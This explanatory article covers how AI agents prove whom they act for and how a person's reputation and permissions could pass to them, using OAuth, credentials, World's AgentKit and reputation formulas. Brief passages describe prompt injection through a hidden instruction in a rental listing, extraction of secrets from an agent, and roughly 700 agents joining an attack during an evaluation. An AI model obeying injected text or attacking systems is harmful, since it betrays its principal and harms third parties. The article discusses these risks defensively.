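# Passing a person's reputation to AI agents, and limiting the data, money and services they can use

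## What an agent needs before it can act for someone

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages or buying things, for a person or organisation, called its principal. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a working draft by a single author at a security company, describes an agent as typically combining a language model that selects the next action, tools that carry it out, and a program that runs both in a loop. Sharif adds that the internet's login systems are designed for a person who signs in and then supervises what follows, while an agent works mostly without that supervision.

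A service must decide whether to trust an agent and what to let it do. Reputation, a record of past conduct attached to an identity, helps the service decide whether to trust the agent. Permissions set what the agent may do. A new agent has no record of its own, so one proposal is reputation inheritance, in which the reputation of the principal, the person the agent acts for, counts wholly or partly for the agent.

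Standards for agent identity and authorization are new. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a consultation on how an agent might prove its authority to perform an action and how to tie its identity to a human's (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The first effort covered only agents inside an enterprise and left out external agents from untrusted sources. A private person's agent is usually one of those to a shop or booking site. NIST has since extended the work to consumers in its ten design tenets of October 2026, but it concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

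### Booking a trip for Maya

Maya, an invented traveller, has 100 ratings from hosts on a home-rental site, 98 good and 2 bad. She asks an agent to book her a trip for at most $1,500 and wants it to use her mailbox, calendar and payment card. Giving the agent some of her authority in this way is called delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar holiday booking to show where ordinary web access is no longer enough.

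The agent starts by searching the web for flights and homes. Anyone may read those pages, so it needs no authority from Maya, although some sites try to block bots.

Next, the agent needs Maya's free dates. Her calendar provider stores calendars for many people, so it has to find out whose agent this is and what the agent may do with her calendar. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation establishes what the requester may do. Maya might let the agent read her calendar and add an entry for the trip, but not delete anything. The resources and actions she allows are the scope of her grant. The provider has less reason to ask whether the agent is trustworthy in general, since the calendar is Maya's and she has chosen to trust the agent with it.

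The agent looks in the mailbox for the airline's confirmation. The provider again has to check whose agent it is and what she has allowed, and overly broad permission does more harm here. The agent needs only a handful of messages, but access to the whole mailbox would include her private ones, and permission to send would let the agent write to anyone in her name.

When the agent books the flight, the airline probably cares most about whether the payment goes through, because it sells to strangers all day. The main question is then whether Maya authorised this agent to make this card charge. South and colleagues would have the agent obtain authority to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit. They reject pasting the card number into the agent's instructions and telling it to keep to a budget, because the budget would then hold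 only as long as the model behaved reliably and no attacker manipulated it.

The rental site is the hardest case, because a host there is about to let someone into a home. The host can see that 98 of Maya's 100 ratings are good, but her agent has no ratings, so if it opens its own account, it looks like any newcomer. For Maya's record to count, the site needs evidence that the agent is hers. This could be a credential, which is a digitally signed statement about its holder that others can check. Even then, Maya's ratings are a fair guide only to the stay itself, since she will be the guest. The host can't tell from them whether her agent answers messages truthfully or cancels at the last minute.

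South and colleagues argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions its actions require. A host could verify all three and still not know whether to accept a booking.

### Why sharing a password fails

Maya could skip most of this by giving the agent her passwords. That works on any site with a login form, and the site doesn't have to change anything. People seem to be doing this. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST, in an August 2026 post, listed oversharing credentials with agents among the problems it was seeing in practice.

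People were giving their passwords to other companies' applications before AI agents existed. Hardt (2012) opened *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard that many sites use to let one application reach data held by another, with a list of the problems this causes. The application gets far broader access than its job requires, and the owner cannot restrict it to part of her data or to a period of time. She cannot shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all of them. A break-in at any one of them exposes the password and all the data it protects. If Maya gave an agent her password so that it could find one confirmation, the agent could do anything in her mailbox that she can. She could not later let it keep reading messages but stop it from sending them.

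If a person and an agent use the same credentials, the service cannot tell them apart. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives the example of a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a personal secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the member cannot shut the friend out without changing the code for both of them, and the club cannot tell which of them came in on a given night. The report calls this impersonation and reserves the word "delegation" for grants that the owner can withdraw separately and whose use others can trace to the person who received them. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion article in FedScoop, describes the same problem in office systems, where a log may show that an employee's account opened a file but not whether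 the employee or an agent opened it.

Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent built on a language model can keep a secret from someone who asks for it cleverly enough, and they leave open whether anyone will ever build one that can. A stranger's message might therefore extract a password from the agent's working text.

On the rental site, a shared password would also pass on Maya's reputation. The host would see her name and her 98 good ratings, and would accept the booking without knowing that an agent was involved. Anything the agent did badly would go on her record as her own conduct. At a November 2026 webinar, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, advised that agents should have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

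### Signatures, tokens and blockchain accounts

The alternatives to a shared password rest on a few technical parts, which recur in both card systems and blockchain systems.

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key approved a particular message. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has two mathematically related keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Suppose Maya signs an order to book a flat for $640. Her device typically condenses the order into a short digest of fixed length and computes the signature from that digest and her private key. The recipient checks the signature against the order using her public key. If someone has changed $640 to $1,640, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a new signature that passes. A successful check doesn't show who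 owns the key. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. To prevent this, an authority that both sides trust confirms the owner's identity and signs a certificate tying her to the public key. Even then, a signature can't show that Maya read the order, only that someone or something with her key signed it, which is a good reason to give an agent its own key.

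An access token is a string of characters that stands for a limited grant of access. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site, and Maya's calendar works the same way. When the agent asks for access, Maya signs in directly to a server that the calendar provider trusts, and she approves the request there, so the agent never sees her password. The server then issues the agent a token with a stated scope and lifetime. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks it before answering. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get a new access token of the same or narrower scope when the old one expires. Tokens can leak, and Bucci and colleagues note that a bearer token works for anyone who holds it. Sharif also objects that OAuth identifies the registered application but not the particular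 agent running inside it. Newer token designs for delegation try to close this gap.

A blockchain is a ledger that a network of computers maintains jointly, without a bank in charge. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, each account has an address and a balance, and whoever has the private key to an ordinary user's account controls it, according to *Ethereum accounts* on ethereum.org. To pay a host from such an account, Maya signs a transfer. The network checks that the signature came from the account's key, and a counter in the account prevents anyone from submitting the same signed transfer twice. An agent with her private key could spend the entire balance, so sharing the key repeats the mistake of sharing the password. Opening an account is free, and none of the four fields in its record holds a name, so an agent with a bad history could have a clean new account within seconds.

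A smart contract is a program with its own address on the blockchain. Like a user's account, it can hold money, but it has no private key, and its code alone determines where the money goes. *Introduction to smart contracts*, on ethereum.org, credits Nick Szabo with the comparison to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack in return for the right money and a selection, without a shop assistant. Maya could deposit her budget in a contract that pays at the agent's request up to a spending limit, or in one that requires both her signature and the agent's for each payment. The code has no data about events outside the blockchain unless a separate service, called an oracle, supplies it. A contract could therefore hold the agent to $1,500 and still pay for a flat that does not exist, and interactions with a contract are irreversible.

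### What reputation does and what permissions do

Sharif's framework has separate layers for authorisation, which determines whether an agent may take an action, and trust, which determines whether to keep dealing with the agent. Trust depends on how long the other party has known the agent, what it has done, and what others report about it. An agent with permission to make a payment might still be refused because its recent behaviour looks odd. The framework is one vendor's work in progress, but the distinction does not depend on it.

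Let p be the chance that an agent misuses Maya's card on a given trip, and L the most it could take. Her expected loss per trip is at most p × L. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent misuses the card on one trip in 50 and the card has $10,000 of credit. Her expected loss is at most $200, and her worst case is $10,000. If she uses ratings to choose an agent that misuses the card half as often, the expected loss falls to $100, but the worst case stays at $10,000. If she instead keeps the original agent and caps its spending at $1,500, the expected loss falls to $30 and the worst case to $1,500. Reputation helps her estimate p, but a permission sets L even when that estimate is badly wrong.

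The spending cap protects Maya's money but does little to protect the host, because a guest within budget can still wreck the furniture. The host has to rely on her record, which suggests about one poor stay in fifty if she behaves as she has before. A stranger needs this kind of information to decide whether to deal with the agent at all, and none of Maya's settings provide it.

Permissions also leave gaps that only an agent's good conduct can fill. The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, is to give each user and program only the permissions its job requires. In a simple example from Bucci and colleagues, an agent that should check a bank balance gets no permission to spend. People can work out beforehand which permissions ordinary software needs, but an agent built on a language model chooses its steps as it works, so the permissions it needs change during the task.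 Booth and colleagues pose this difficulty as an open question. Maya's agent may discover that the only trip under $1,500 means moving a dentist's appointment. If her permissions don't cover that, the agent has to stop and ask her. Permissions broad enough to cover every such surprise would also allow a good deal she would not want.

The difficulty with reputation is finding someone it can belong to. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to the identification number of a car that has just hit yours, when you want to know who was driving. They argue that an agent that exists for seconds cannot be held responsible for harm, and that a malicious operator can start another one. Responsibility has to rest with whoever set the task, or perhaps with the suppliers of the agent, the model or the tools. This is the best reason for the rental site to rely on Maya's 98 good ratings rather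 than on the agent itself, but it can do so only if it can establish that the agent is hers. Eichholtzer's assessment of what governments have today suggests that this is still some way off. She rated the means of authenticating the person who approves an action as strong, and the means of establishing on whose behalf an agent acts as partial. Biometric Update reports that she marked the means of confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority as "to be built".

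## Proving which person an agent acts for

Anyone can write software and claim that it is Maya's assistant, so before the rental site applies her 98 good ratings to her agent, it needs evidence that an impostor could not produce. The available designs differ mainly in how much they reveal, from identifying Maya as the agent's owner to showing only that the agent belongs to some real person.

### Three linked tokens

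South and colleagues start from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a widely used extension of OAuth 2.0 that also tells an application who the user is. When someone signs in to a shop with an account from a large email company, that company usually acts as the "OpenID provider". It checks the user's password and sends the shop an ID token, a short signed statement about the user.

The proposal leaves the ID token as it is and adds two more. An agent-ID token describes the agent. It might hold only a unique identifier, or also list the agent's abilities and limitations. A delegation token links the person to the agent. Maya signs it, and it can contain a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each of the other two tokens. It also specifies what the agent may do, and either when the permission expires or where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.

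To set this up, Maya signs in to her provider and registers the agent there, which the agent's vendor could do for her in the background. She then signs the delegation token. When the agent arrives at the rental site to book a flat for $640, the site makes these checks:

1. It verifies the provider's signature on the ID token, which establishes that the user is Maya.
2. It verifies that the agent-ID token was properly issued.
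3. It verifies Maya's signature on the delegation token and compares the fingerprints in it with the other two tokens. If someone has attached her delegation to a different agent, they won't match.
4. It confirms that the grant has not expired and that Maya has not revoked it.
5. It compares the booking with the scope of the grant.

The site still has to connect this Maya with the account that has the ratings. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account, a stronger form of digital identity, or an account within a particular organisation. An account on the rental site would suit Maya best, because her ratings are there. A link to her email is weaker, because anyone who broke into her mailbox could approve an agent in her name.

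The ID token is supposed to be the same as in everyday logins, but those tokens identify an account and don't normally include the user's public key. The site would therefore need another way to learn which public key is Maya's. It should also make the agent sign a fresh message with the agent's own key, because otherwise anyone who copied the three tokens could present them.

A description of the agent can matter as much as proof of which person it acts for. In a hypothetical example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever the doctor can. The agent can read only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment. If its credentials had listed that limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

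### Signed credentials in a wallet

OpenID Connect generally depends on a central provider, which may be able to log the sites that Maya's agent visits. Verifiable credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, avoid this dependence. An issuer, such as a government or a bank, signs a statement about Maya, and she keeps it in a wallet, an app that stores credentials and keys. Her agent can present it directly to a site, which checks the issuer's signature. According to Biometric Update, Eichholtzer, of the World Bank, compared such a credential to a sealed letter of authority that someone can check even offline.

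A wallet can also support selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal only the information a service needs. For example, Maya's agent can show a car-hire firm that she has a valid licence without revealing where she lives.

Login systems have well-tested ways to renew tokens, withdraw them and restrict them to one recipient. South and colleagues note that credentials need more work to match this at scale. For example, a site that checks a credential offline cannot find out that Maya withdrew it this morning. Finland's Suomi.fi lets services check in real time whether one person may act for another. The answer is current, but the register has to handle a query each time. South and colleagues expect a mixture of login tokens and credentials to be most practical. For example, an agent-ID token could contain a credential, and a site could accept it through its existing login software.

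Neither format proves who had the right to grant the authority. Maya is delegating her own authority, but a parent may authorise an agent for a child, and a director may authorise one for a company. Eichholtzer therefore wants every grant to record the principal (whom the agent acts for) separately from the grantor (who authorised it), along with the actor, the permitted acts, their limits and whether the actor may delegate further. She rated as weak the existing ways of proving that someone may represent a company.

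### Proofs that don't reveal who someone is

Selective disclosure doesn't always prevent tracking. An ordinary signature on Maya's credential works like a serial number, so two sites that compare records can see that the same person visited both. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting Maya prove to a site that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In 1989, the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a scheme for proving that you know a secret number without disclosing it. Suppose Maya's secret number is x = 7, and all results are remainders after division by 23. Her public key is 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13. She wants to prove that she knows the 7 behind this 13.

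Maya picks a random number r, say 4, and sends the site 2⁴ = 16. The site replies with a random challenge c, say 3. She then calculates s = r + c × x = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so she can send 25 − 22 = 3 instead. The site checks whether 2ˢ equals 16 × 13ᶜ. 2³ is 8, and 16 × 13³ also leaves a remainder of 8, so the proof passes.

Someone who did not know x could prepare for one challenge by guessing it in advance, but could not answer the others, because anyone who could answer two different challenges to the same opening number could calculate x from the difference between the answers. The site learns nothing about x, because the random r hides it and Maya chooses a new r every time. With numbers this small, anyone could find 7 by trial and error, so real systems use numbers far too large for this to work.

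More elaborate proofs of this kind can show that a person is over 18, or is on a list of verified people, without identifying the person. McConvey (2026) reports in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that World, an identity network that Sam Altman co-founded, has released an open-source toolkit for making these proofs on phones.

A site that offers one free trial per person still has to notice when the same person comes back. World uses a nullifier for this. docs.rs' *world-id-primitives 0.8.0*, a library of World's own code, defines it as an identifier derived from the user, the service and the action, which lets the service detect duplicates without learning who the user is. In simplified form,

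N = H(k, service, action)

where k is a secret that only Maya has and H is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. If she asks for the same free trial twice, N comes out the same and the site can refuse her. At another site N looks unrelated. The accompanying zero-knowledge proof assures the site that she calculated N from the secret of a registered person and did not make it up.

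This protects her only if nobody can guess the secret. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would create nullifiers from ordinary accounts such as Google's. An email address is easy to guess, so a single server that generated the nullifiers could try one account after another until it found a match. The proposal divides the work among several servers to prevent this.

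### One person with many agents

World's AgentKit, launched in beta in March 2026, applies these methods to agents. It addresses the Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to gain influence or take more than a fair share. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes AgentKit as a way for verified people to delegate their World ID to agents. To issue this ID, World scans a person's irises once with a device called the Orb, to check that she is human and has not registered before.

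bykamo, a developer in Kyoto, registered his agent this way and stresses in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0* that the agent never receives the World ID itself. He created a separate pair of keys for the agent and kept the private key on his computer. He then ran a registration command, which displayed a QR code, and scanned the code with World's phone app. The app generated a zero-knowledge proof from his World ID, and a smart contract called AgentBook recorded the agent's address next to his nullifier. World paid the blockchain fee.

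Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes what happens when such an agent contacts a search engine meant for use by software. If the agent sends a request without an account, the service replies with a price and a message to sign. The agent signs the message with its registered key. The service checks the signature, looks up the agent's address in AgentBook and obtains an anonymous identifier for the human behind the agent. It then checks how many free requests that human has left.

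Each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free page fetches a month. If Maya registers ten agents, their addresses all lead to the same human identifier, so the agents share 100 free searches instead of getting 1,000. Once these run out, her agents can pay through x402, a protocol for automatic payments. Unregistered agents can also pay, but they get no free requests. A second company, Browserbase, reserves some of the web browsers it runs for agents linked to a verified human.

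The same count can limit ticket sales. If a site allows each person m tickets, a buyer with n agents gets m tickets instead of n × m. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, World demonstrated this by giving away 500 hats, one per person, and people in the US, Germany, Japan and the UK claimed all of them. Extra agents did not make anyone eligible for more. One recipient, bykamo, noticed that his discount code ended in the same characters as his nullifier. He suspects that the shop calculates the code from the nullifier, in which case a second request would produce the same code.

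A free hat gives people little reason to cheat, so the giveaway did not test how hard it is to get many World IDs. Someone who wanted 500 concert seats, sold one per person, would need 500 World IDs, perhaps rented from other people. That is still a tougher obstacle than a fee. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer who worked on AgentKit argues that payments slow abuse but can't enforce uniqueness. A $1 charge won't deter a reseller who expects to make $100 on each ticket. For ticket sales, he recommends using both a fee and a proof-of-human check.

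World has since changed the underlying system. World ID 4.0, unveiled in April 2026, replaced an ID tied to one device with an account that people can recover and use on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The engineer said that AgentKit benefits from the new account features and that future versions would accept other evidence, such as passports with a chip. In October, World added tools for banks that combine agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

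The October tools include World ID for Agents, which lets a person delegate credentials about herself to an agent, as well as proof that she is human. The Paypers' *World ID targets finance impersonation* reports that more than 18 million people have a World proof of humanity. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a rental site that required this proof would turn away nearly all its customers.

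For Maya's booking, the original AgentKit check provides less than the three tokens do. The host would learn that the agent acts for one real person, but not that the person is Maya, so her ratings would not count unless she separately linked her rental account. The search service's procedure also includes no check of what the person has allowed the agent to do. This procedure works well for rationing, where everyone gets the same share, but a host choosing a guest needs to know whose record to look at.

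### Privacy and accountability

Maya has good reasons to want her agent's visits to different sites kept separate. It might look up a medical condition on one site and compare job offers on another. If both sites saw the same permanent identifier, they could combine their records, and anyone who later connected the identifier with her name would have the combined history. But the operator of a site harmed by an agent's behaviour needs to recognise the person behind it next time, and would probably like to warn other sites.

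World ID 4.0 uses single-use nullifiers that are specific to each service, so sites can't match them with one another, Mobile ID World reports. AgentBook seems to weaken this privacy protection. It is a shared public registry, and as Exa describes the lookup, different agents of one person lead to the same human identifier. If other sites get the same identifier from the registry, they could compare records and link all of Maya's agents, even without knowing her name.

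hamr0, in *zkagent*, proposes a compromise that so far exists only as a plan. A person would scan a passport once, and each website would see one stable, anonymous tag for her and all her agents. The tag would differ between websites, but a site that banned it would shut out every agent she later created. That is meant to stop whitewashing, in which someone abandons an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one. hamr0's plan relies on people having no second passport to register with, but dual nationals do have one.

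A tag of this kind makes someone accountable on only one site. An agent that defrauds a host can move to a competing site and get a new tag. The second site could ask for proof of a good record elsewhere, and a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that at least 95% of Maya's ratings are good without revealing which account is hers. But if her next stay went badly, the second site would not know which account to report it against. Bad conduct can count against her on both sites only if someone is able to link her two identities, so her privacy depends on who can link them and what would make them do it.

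### Standards in late 2026

The parts of these designs are more settled than the ways of combining them. OAuth, OpenID Connect and verifiable credentials were all standards before South and colleagues proposed the delegation token, and they left fully combining the login tokens with credentials for later. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, has had a general standard for signing web requests since 2024. A site can use it to check which key signed a request, but not which person the key's holder acts for.

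Several bodies are now trying to fill this gap. NIST has so far produced a consultation and a set of design tenets. W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026) is a June notice proposing a community group on how agents should declare what they are, and is still far from a finished standard. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The focus group can't issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to bodies that can, such as the ITU's own security study group. That study group's work items on AI agents grew from 8 to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update.

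Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the study group, said that standards bodies could not wait for the market to mature, as they usually do, because agents already act without verifiable identity or proof of authority. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the focus group, wants to avoid what happened with digital identity for people, where national systems still work poorly across borders after years of effort. Her group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November, so an international standard based on its work is unlikely before 2027.

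### What a valid link leaves unproved

If all the pieces were in place and Maya's agent passed every check, the rental site could verify that the agent was hers and that she had allowed it to book a flat for up to $1,500, but not that she wanted this flat. A dishonest host could hide an instruction in a listing that tells visiting agents to book it at once. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads causes it to follow someone other than its principal. The agent's three tokens would still be valid after such an attack.

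A thief who copied the agent's private key would also pass the check. bykamo kept his agent's key in a file on his own computer, and the registry would keep linking that key to him no matter who used it, at least until someone removed the entry. The key also does not prove that an AI model is involved, since a person or a simple script could sign the same message.

The link also reveals little about the agent's competence. An agent-ID token can list the agent's abilities, but a signature on the list shows only who vouched for it. Maya could also switch to a cheaper, less capable model and keep the same key, and a site that recognised the agent by its key would not detect the change.

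Knowing whom agents act for does not ensure that they behave safely. William Zhang of the World Bank compared running a system of agents to hosting a party for teenagers, who might wreck the house as a group even if the host checked who they were at the door, Biometric Update reports. Zhang pointed to July 2026, when roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI was running those agents, and knowing whose they were would not have stopped them. Zhang wants operators to monitor what agents do, individually and together, and to be able to suspend them before the damage spreads.

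## How a person's reputation could pass to an agent

Once the rental site is satisfied that the agent belongs to Maya, it still has to decide how much her 98 good ratings count for an agent that has never booked anything. It also has to decide whose record suffers if the agent lets a host down. The two decisions are linked, because someone who risks nothing by lending her reputation has little reason to be careful about whom she lends it to.

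### Four possible rules

Under full inheritance, the site copies Maya's whole record to the agent. The agent's own jobs then add to the copy but don't affect her record. Maya gains the most from abusing this rule, because she can run a careless agent, delete it after a bad week and give its replacement a fresh copy.

Under partial inheritance, the site copies only some of the evidence. A tenth, for example, would be 9.8 good ratings and 0.2 bad ones. Maya still risks nothing and can still replace a bad agent, but each copy counts for less, and the agent's own jobs outweigh the copied ratings sooner.

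Under vouching, the agent starts without ratings, and Maya promises to answer for it. If the agent misbehaves, she is penalized. The penalty might be bad ratings on her own record or the loss of a stake, money she deposits and forfeits if misconduct is proven. Suppose a dishonest owner can gain $600 by having her agent cheat a host, and the site catches half of these frauds. If she keeps the $600 either way, her expected loss of half the stake must exceed $600 to deter her, so the stake must be more than $1,200. But if the site pays forfeited money to hosts, a large stake can tempt them to make false complaints for profit.

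Under a single record, the agent has no score of its own. Hosts see Maya's score, and the site adds every agent's jobs to it, so each agent benefits from her full reputation and everything it does counts towards her score. This is much like sharing her password, except that the site would know which jobs an agent did. Replacing an agent no longer helps her, because its jobs stay on her record. She could still pad that record by having an agent make hundreds of trivial bookings that are hard to get wrong. The rule also benefits the agent's supplier, since its software's mistakes go on its customers' records.

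### What each rule does to the score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that turns ratings into an estimate of the chance that the next job goes well:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

This is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the ratings so far. With no ratings, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, so a newcomer scores 1/2. Seven good ratings and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.80, a little below the raw 7/8, because eight ratings are not much evidence. Maya's 98 good ratings and 2 bad ones give 99/102 = 0.97.

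As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose her agent then does five good jobs and five bad ones.

| Rule | Score hosts see at the start | After 5 good and 5 bad jobs | Maya's own score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inheritance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| A tenth of her evidence | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Full inheritance | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Single record | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Full inheritance hides the agent's failures. A host who saw 0.93 would expect about one poor job in 14, but the agent has failed at half of its jobs. If it failed every time, its score would fall below 0.50 only after 97 failures, compared with ten if it had inherited a tenth. Maya could also restore the score by replacing the agent, from 0.93 to 0.97 with full inheritance and from 0.72 to 0.90 with a tenth. With a single record, the replacement would start at 0.93.

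The choice of a tenth is arbitrary. The right share depends on how well people's conduct predicts their agents' conduct, which a site could estimate by comparing owners' records with their agents' first jobs. The share could also shrink over time. Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of old feedback by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever new feedback arrives. If a site applied a factor of 0.9 to only the inherited ratings, an agent with full inheritance that failed half its jobs would have a score of 0.86 after ten jobs and 0.67 after twenty.

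The economics of group reputation supports this kind of fading. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) argues that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders observe its members imperfectly. Outsiders who could observe each member's conduct perfectly would have no use for the group's average, but members have a reason to protect the group's name only if outsiders can observe some of their conduct. Maya's record can stand in for evidence the site does not yet have about the agent, and it should count for less as that evidence arrives.

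The formula can also be used for vouching. Maya might report that the agent has done 20 jobs well for her in private. Jøsang and Ismail discount feedback based on the reputation of the person giving it, and by their formula 20 good reports from someone with Maya's record would count as about 14. That seems generous, since she has an interest in praising her own agent and her ratings as a guest don't show that she can judge software.

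### A good guest may have a poor trading agent

In *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the economics, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) advise researchers to ask what a seller has a reputation for. They distinguish hidden skill, such as a chef's talent, from hidden choices, such as whether the chef buys fresh ingredients. Maya's ratings mostly show that she chooses to leave flats clean. Her agent does not acquire that habit, and its skill depends on the model and tools its supplier chose. Her ratings might still suggest that she takes care in choosing and supervising an agent, but that is weak evidence about an agent that books flats and even weaker evidence about one that trades shares.

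The same difficulty arises when an agent moves between tasks. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which someone needs a security audit of a blockchain program that handles $10 million. One candidate agent has done 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, checked by automated tests. The other has done only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits with 85% success, which experts reviewed by hand. A system with one overall score would probably choose the agent with 500 tasks. The paper proposes giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work and counting stricter checks for more, so the agent with 30 reviewed audits would get the job.

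Under this approach, the rental site would pass on Maya's ratings only where her conduct and the agent's overlap, such as in honouring a booking. But separate cards leave less evidence for each score. An agent that has done ten jobs perfectly, two in each of five kinds of work, scores 11/12 = 0.92 overall but only 3/4 = 0.75 on each card. *AgentReputation* proposes a design but reports no experiment measuring how much accuracy separate cards would add.

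### One person with ten agents

If Maya runs ten agents and each inherits her full record, the site counts the same 98 good ratings ten times. Suppose each agent then does five good jobs and five bad. Each agent's score would be 0.93. A customer who hired all ten as a team and added up their records would find 1,030 good ratings and 70 bad, for a score of 0.94, even though the agents had failed at 50 of their 100 jobs. Jøsang and Ismail's method for combining feedback requires that each piece of feedback be counted only once. A single record shared by Maya and her agents would meet that condition. It would hold 148 good ratings and 52 bad, and Maya's score would fall to 0.74.

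A site could instead divide a fixed share of her evidence among her agents. If that share were a tenth and ten agents split it, each would start at 0.66 instead of 0.90. This is hard to justify statistically, because her record predicts her tenth agent's conduct about as well as her first's. The advantage is that each agent she adds leaves less evidence for the others.

Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to sell several products under one name, which economists call umbrella branding. *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* (Cabral, 2007) models buyers who can see whether a firm's products work, but not whether the firm took care over them. Suppose a product made carelessly fails 20% of the time and one made with care fails 5% of the time, failures are independent, and buyers abandon a name after any failure. A firm that is careless with two products under separate names has a 20%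 chance of losing each name. If the products share a name, the chance of losing it rises to 36%, which gives the firm a stronger reason to take care. But a careful firm now has a nearly 10% chance of losing the income from both products through bad luck.

Buyers could be more lenient and abandon the shared name only when both products fail together. The careful firm would then lose the name 0.25% of the time and the careless one 4%. Cabral finds that this lenient rule is best for firms that care a great deal about future income. Separate names are best for firms that care somewhat less, and the harsh rule may be the only one that keeps firms careful if they care even less.

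The harsh rule is dangerous for a person with many agents. If each of Maya's ten agents has a 2% chance of a serious accident this month, and a single accident closes her account, she has an 18% chance of losing it. Agents that run on the same model may also fail together, so several failures at once don't necessarily mean she was careless.

If a software error makes a single agent cancel 40 bookings in an afternoon, her score falls from 0.97 to 0.70, because the formula treats the cancellations as 40 separate pieces of evidence even though they share one cause. Counting them as one bad rating would leave her at 0.96, which is fairer to her but gives the next host little warning. A site could show the incident separately or limit how much she can lose from one fault. Vouching already sets such a limit if the stake is all she can lose.

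The supplier's incentives are a further problem. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) models a brand in which a central company works with a different local partner in each market, as a restaurant chain does with its outlets. Good quality requires effort from both. Pooling the ratings from all markets gives a clearer picture of the central company and makes it more careful, but it makes the local partners less careful because neglect in one market barely changes the brand's overall score. The best size for such a brand is therefore finite, and the local partners need a larger share of the revenue than of the costs.

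Maya is like the central company, and the suppliers of her agents are like the local partners. A single record gives her a reason to choose and supervise agents well, but a supplier that collects a flat monthly fee has little to lose from one customer's bad ratings. That is a good argument for keeping a second record for each supplier's product, across all its customers.

A product's record brings its own risk, because one bad release could damage the reputation of every customer's agent. In Tirole's model, a single period of widespread cheating can permanently trap a group in a bad reputation. Members who have already cheated keep cheating because they have less reputation left to protect. New members arrive under suspicion, and honesty can take so long to benefit them that they cheat too. A brief crackdown doesn't repair the damage, and a firm might have to dismiss its entire workforce,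 including the honest workers. Maya can replace all her agents far more easily than a firm can replace its workforce. The model also assumes that members weigh the gain from cheating against their future income, which may describe a supplier better than an agent.

### Rented and sold reputations

If agents inherit copies of Maya's record, she can charge a stranger to register the stranger's agent as her own. Nothing the agent does will lower her score, so any fee is profit. If she has to vouch for the agent or share a single record with it, its misconduct can lower her score, so she has something to lose unless she is about to leave the site.

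People have exploited reputations in this way since the early days of online auctions. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions, so that nobody can use many trivial sales to pad a record or prepare for a large fraud.

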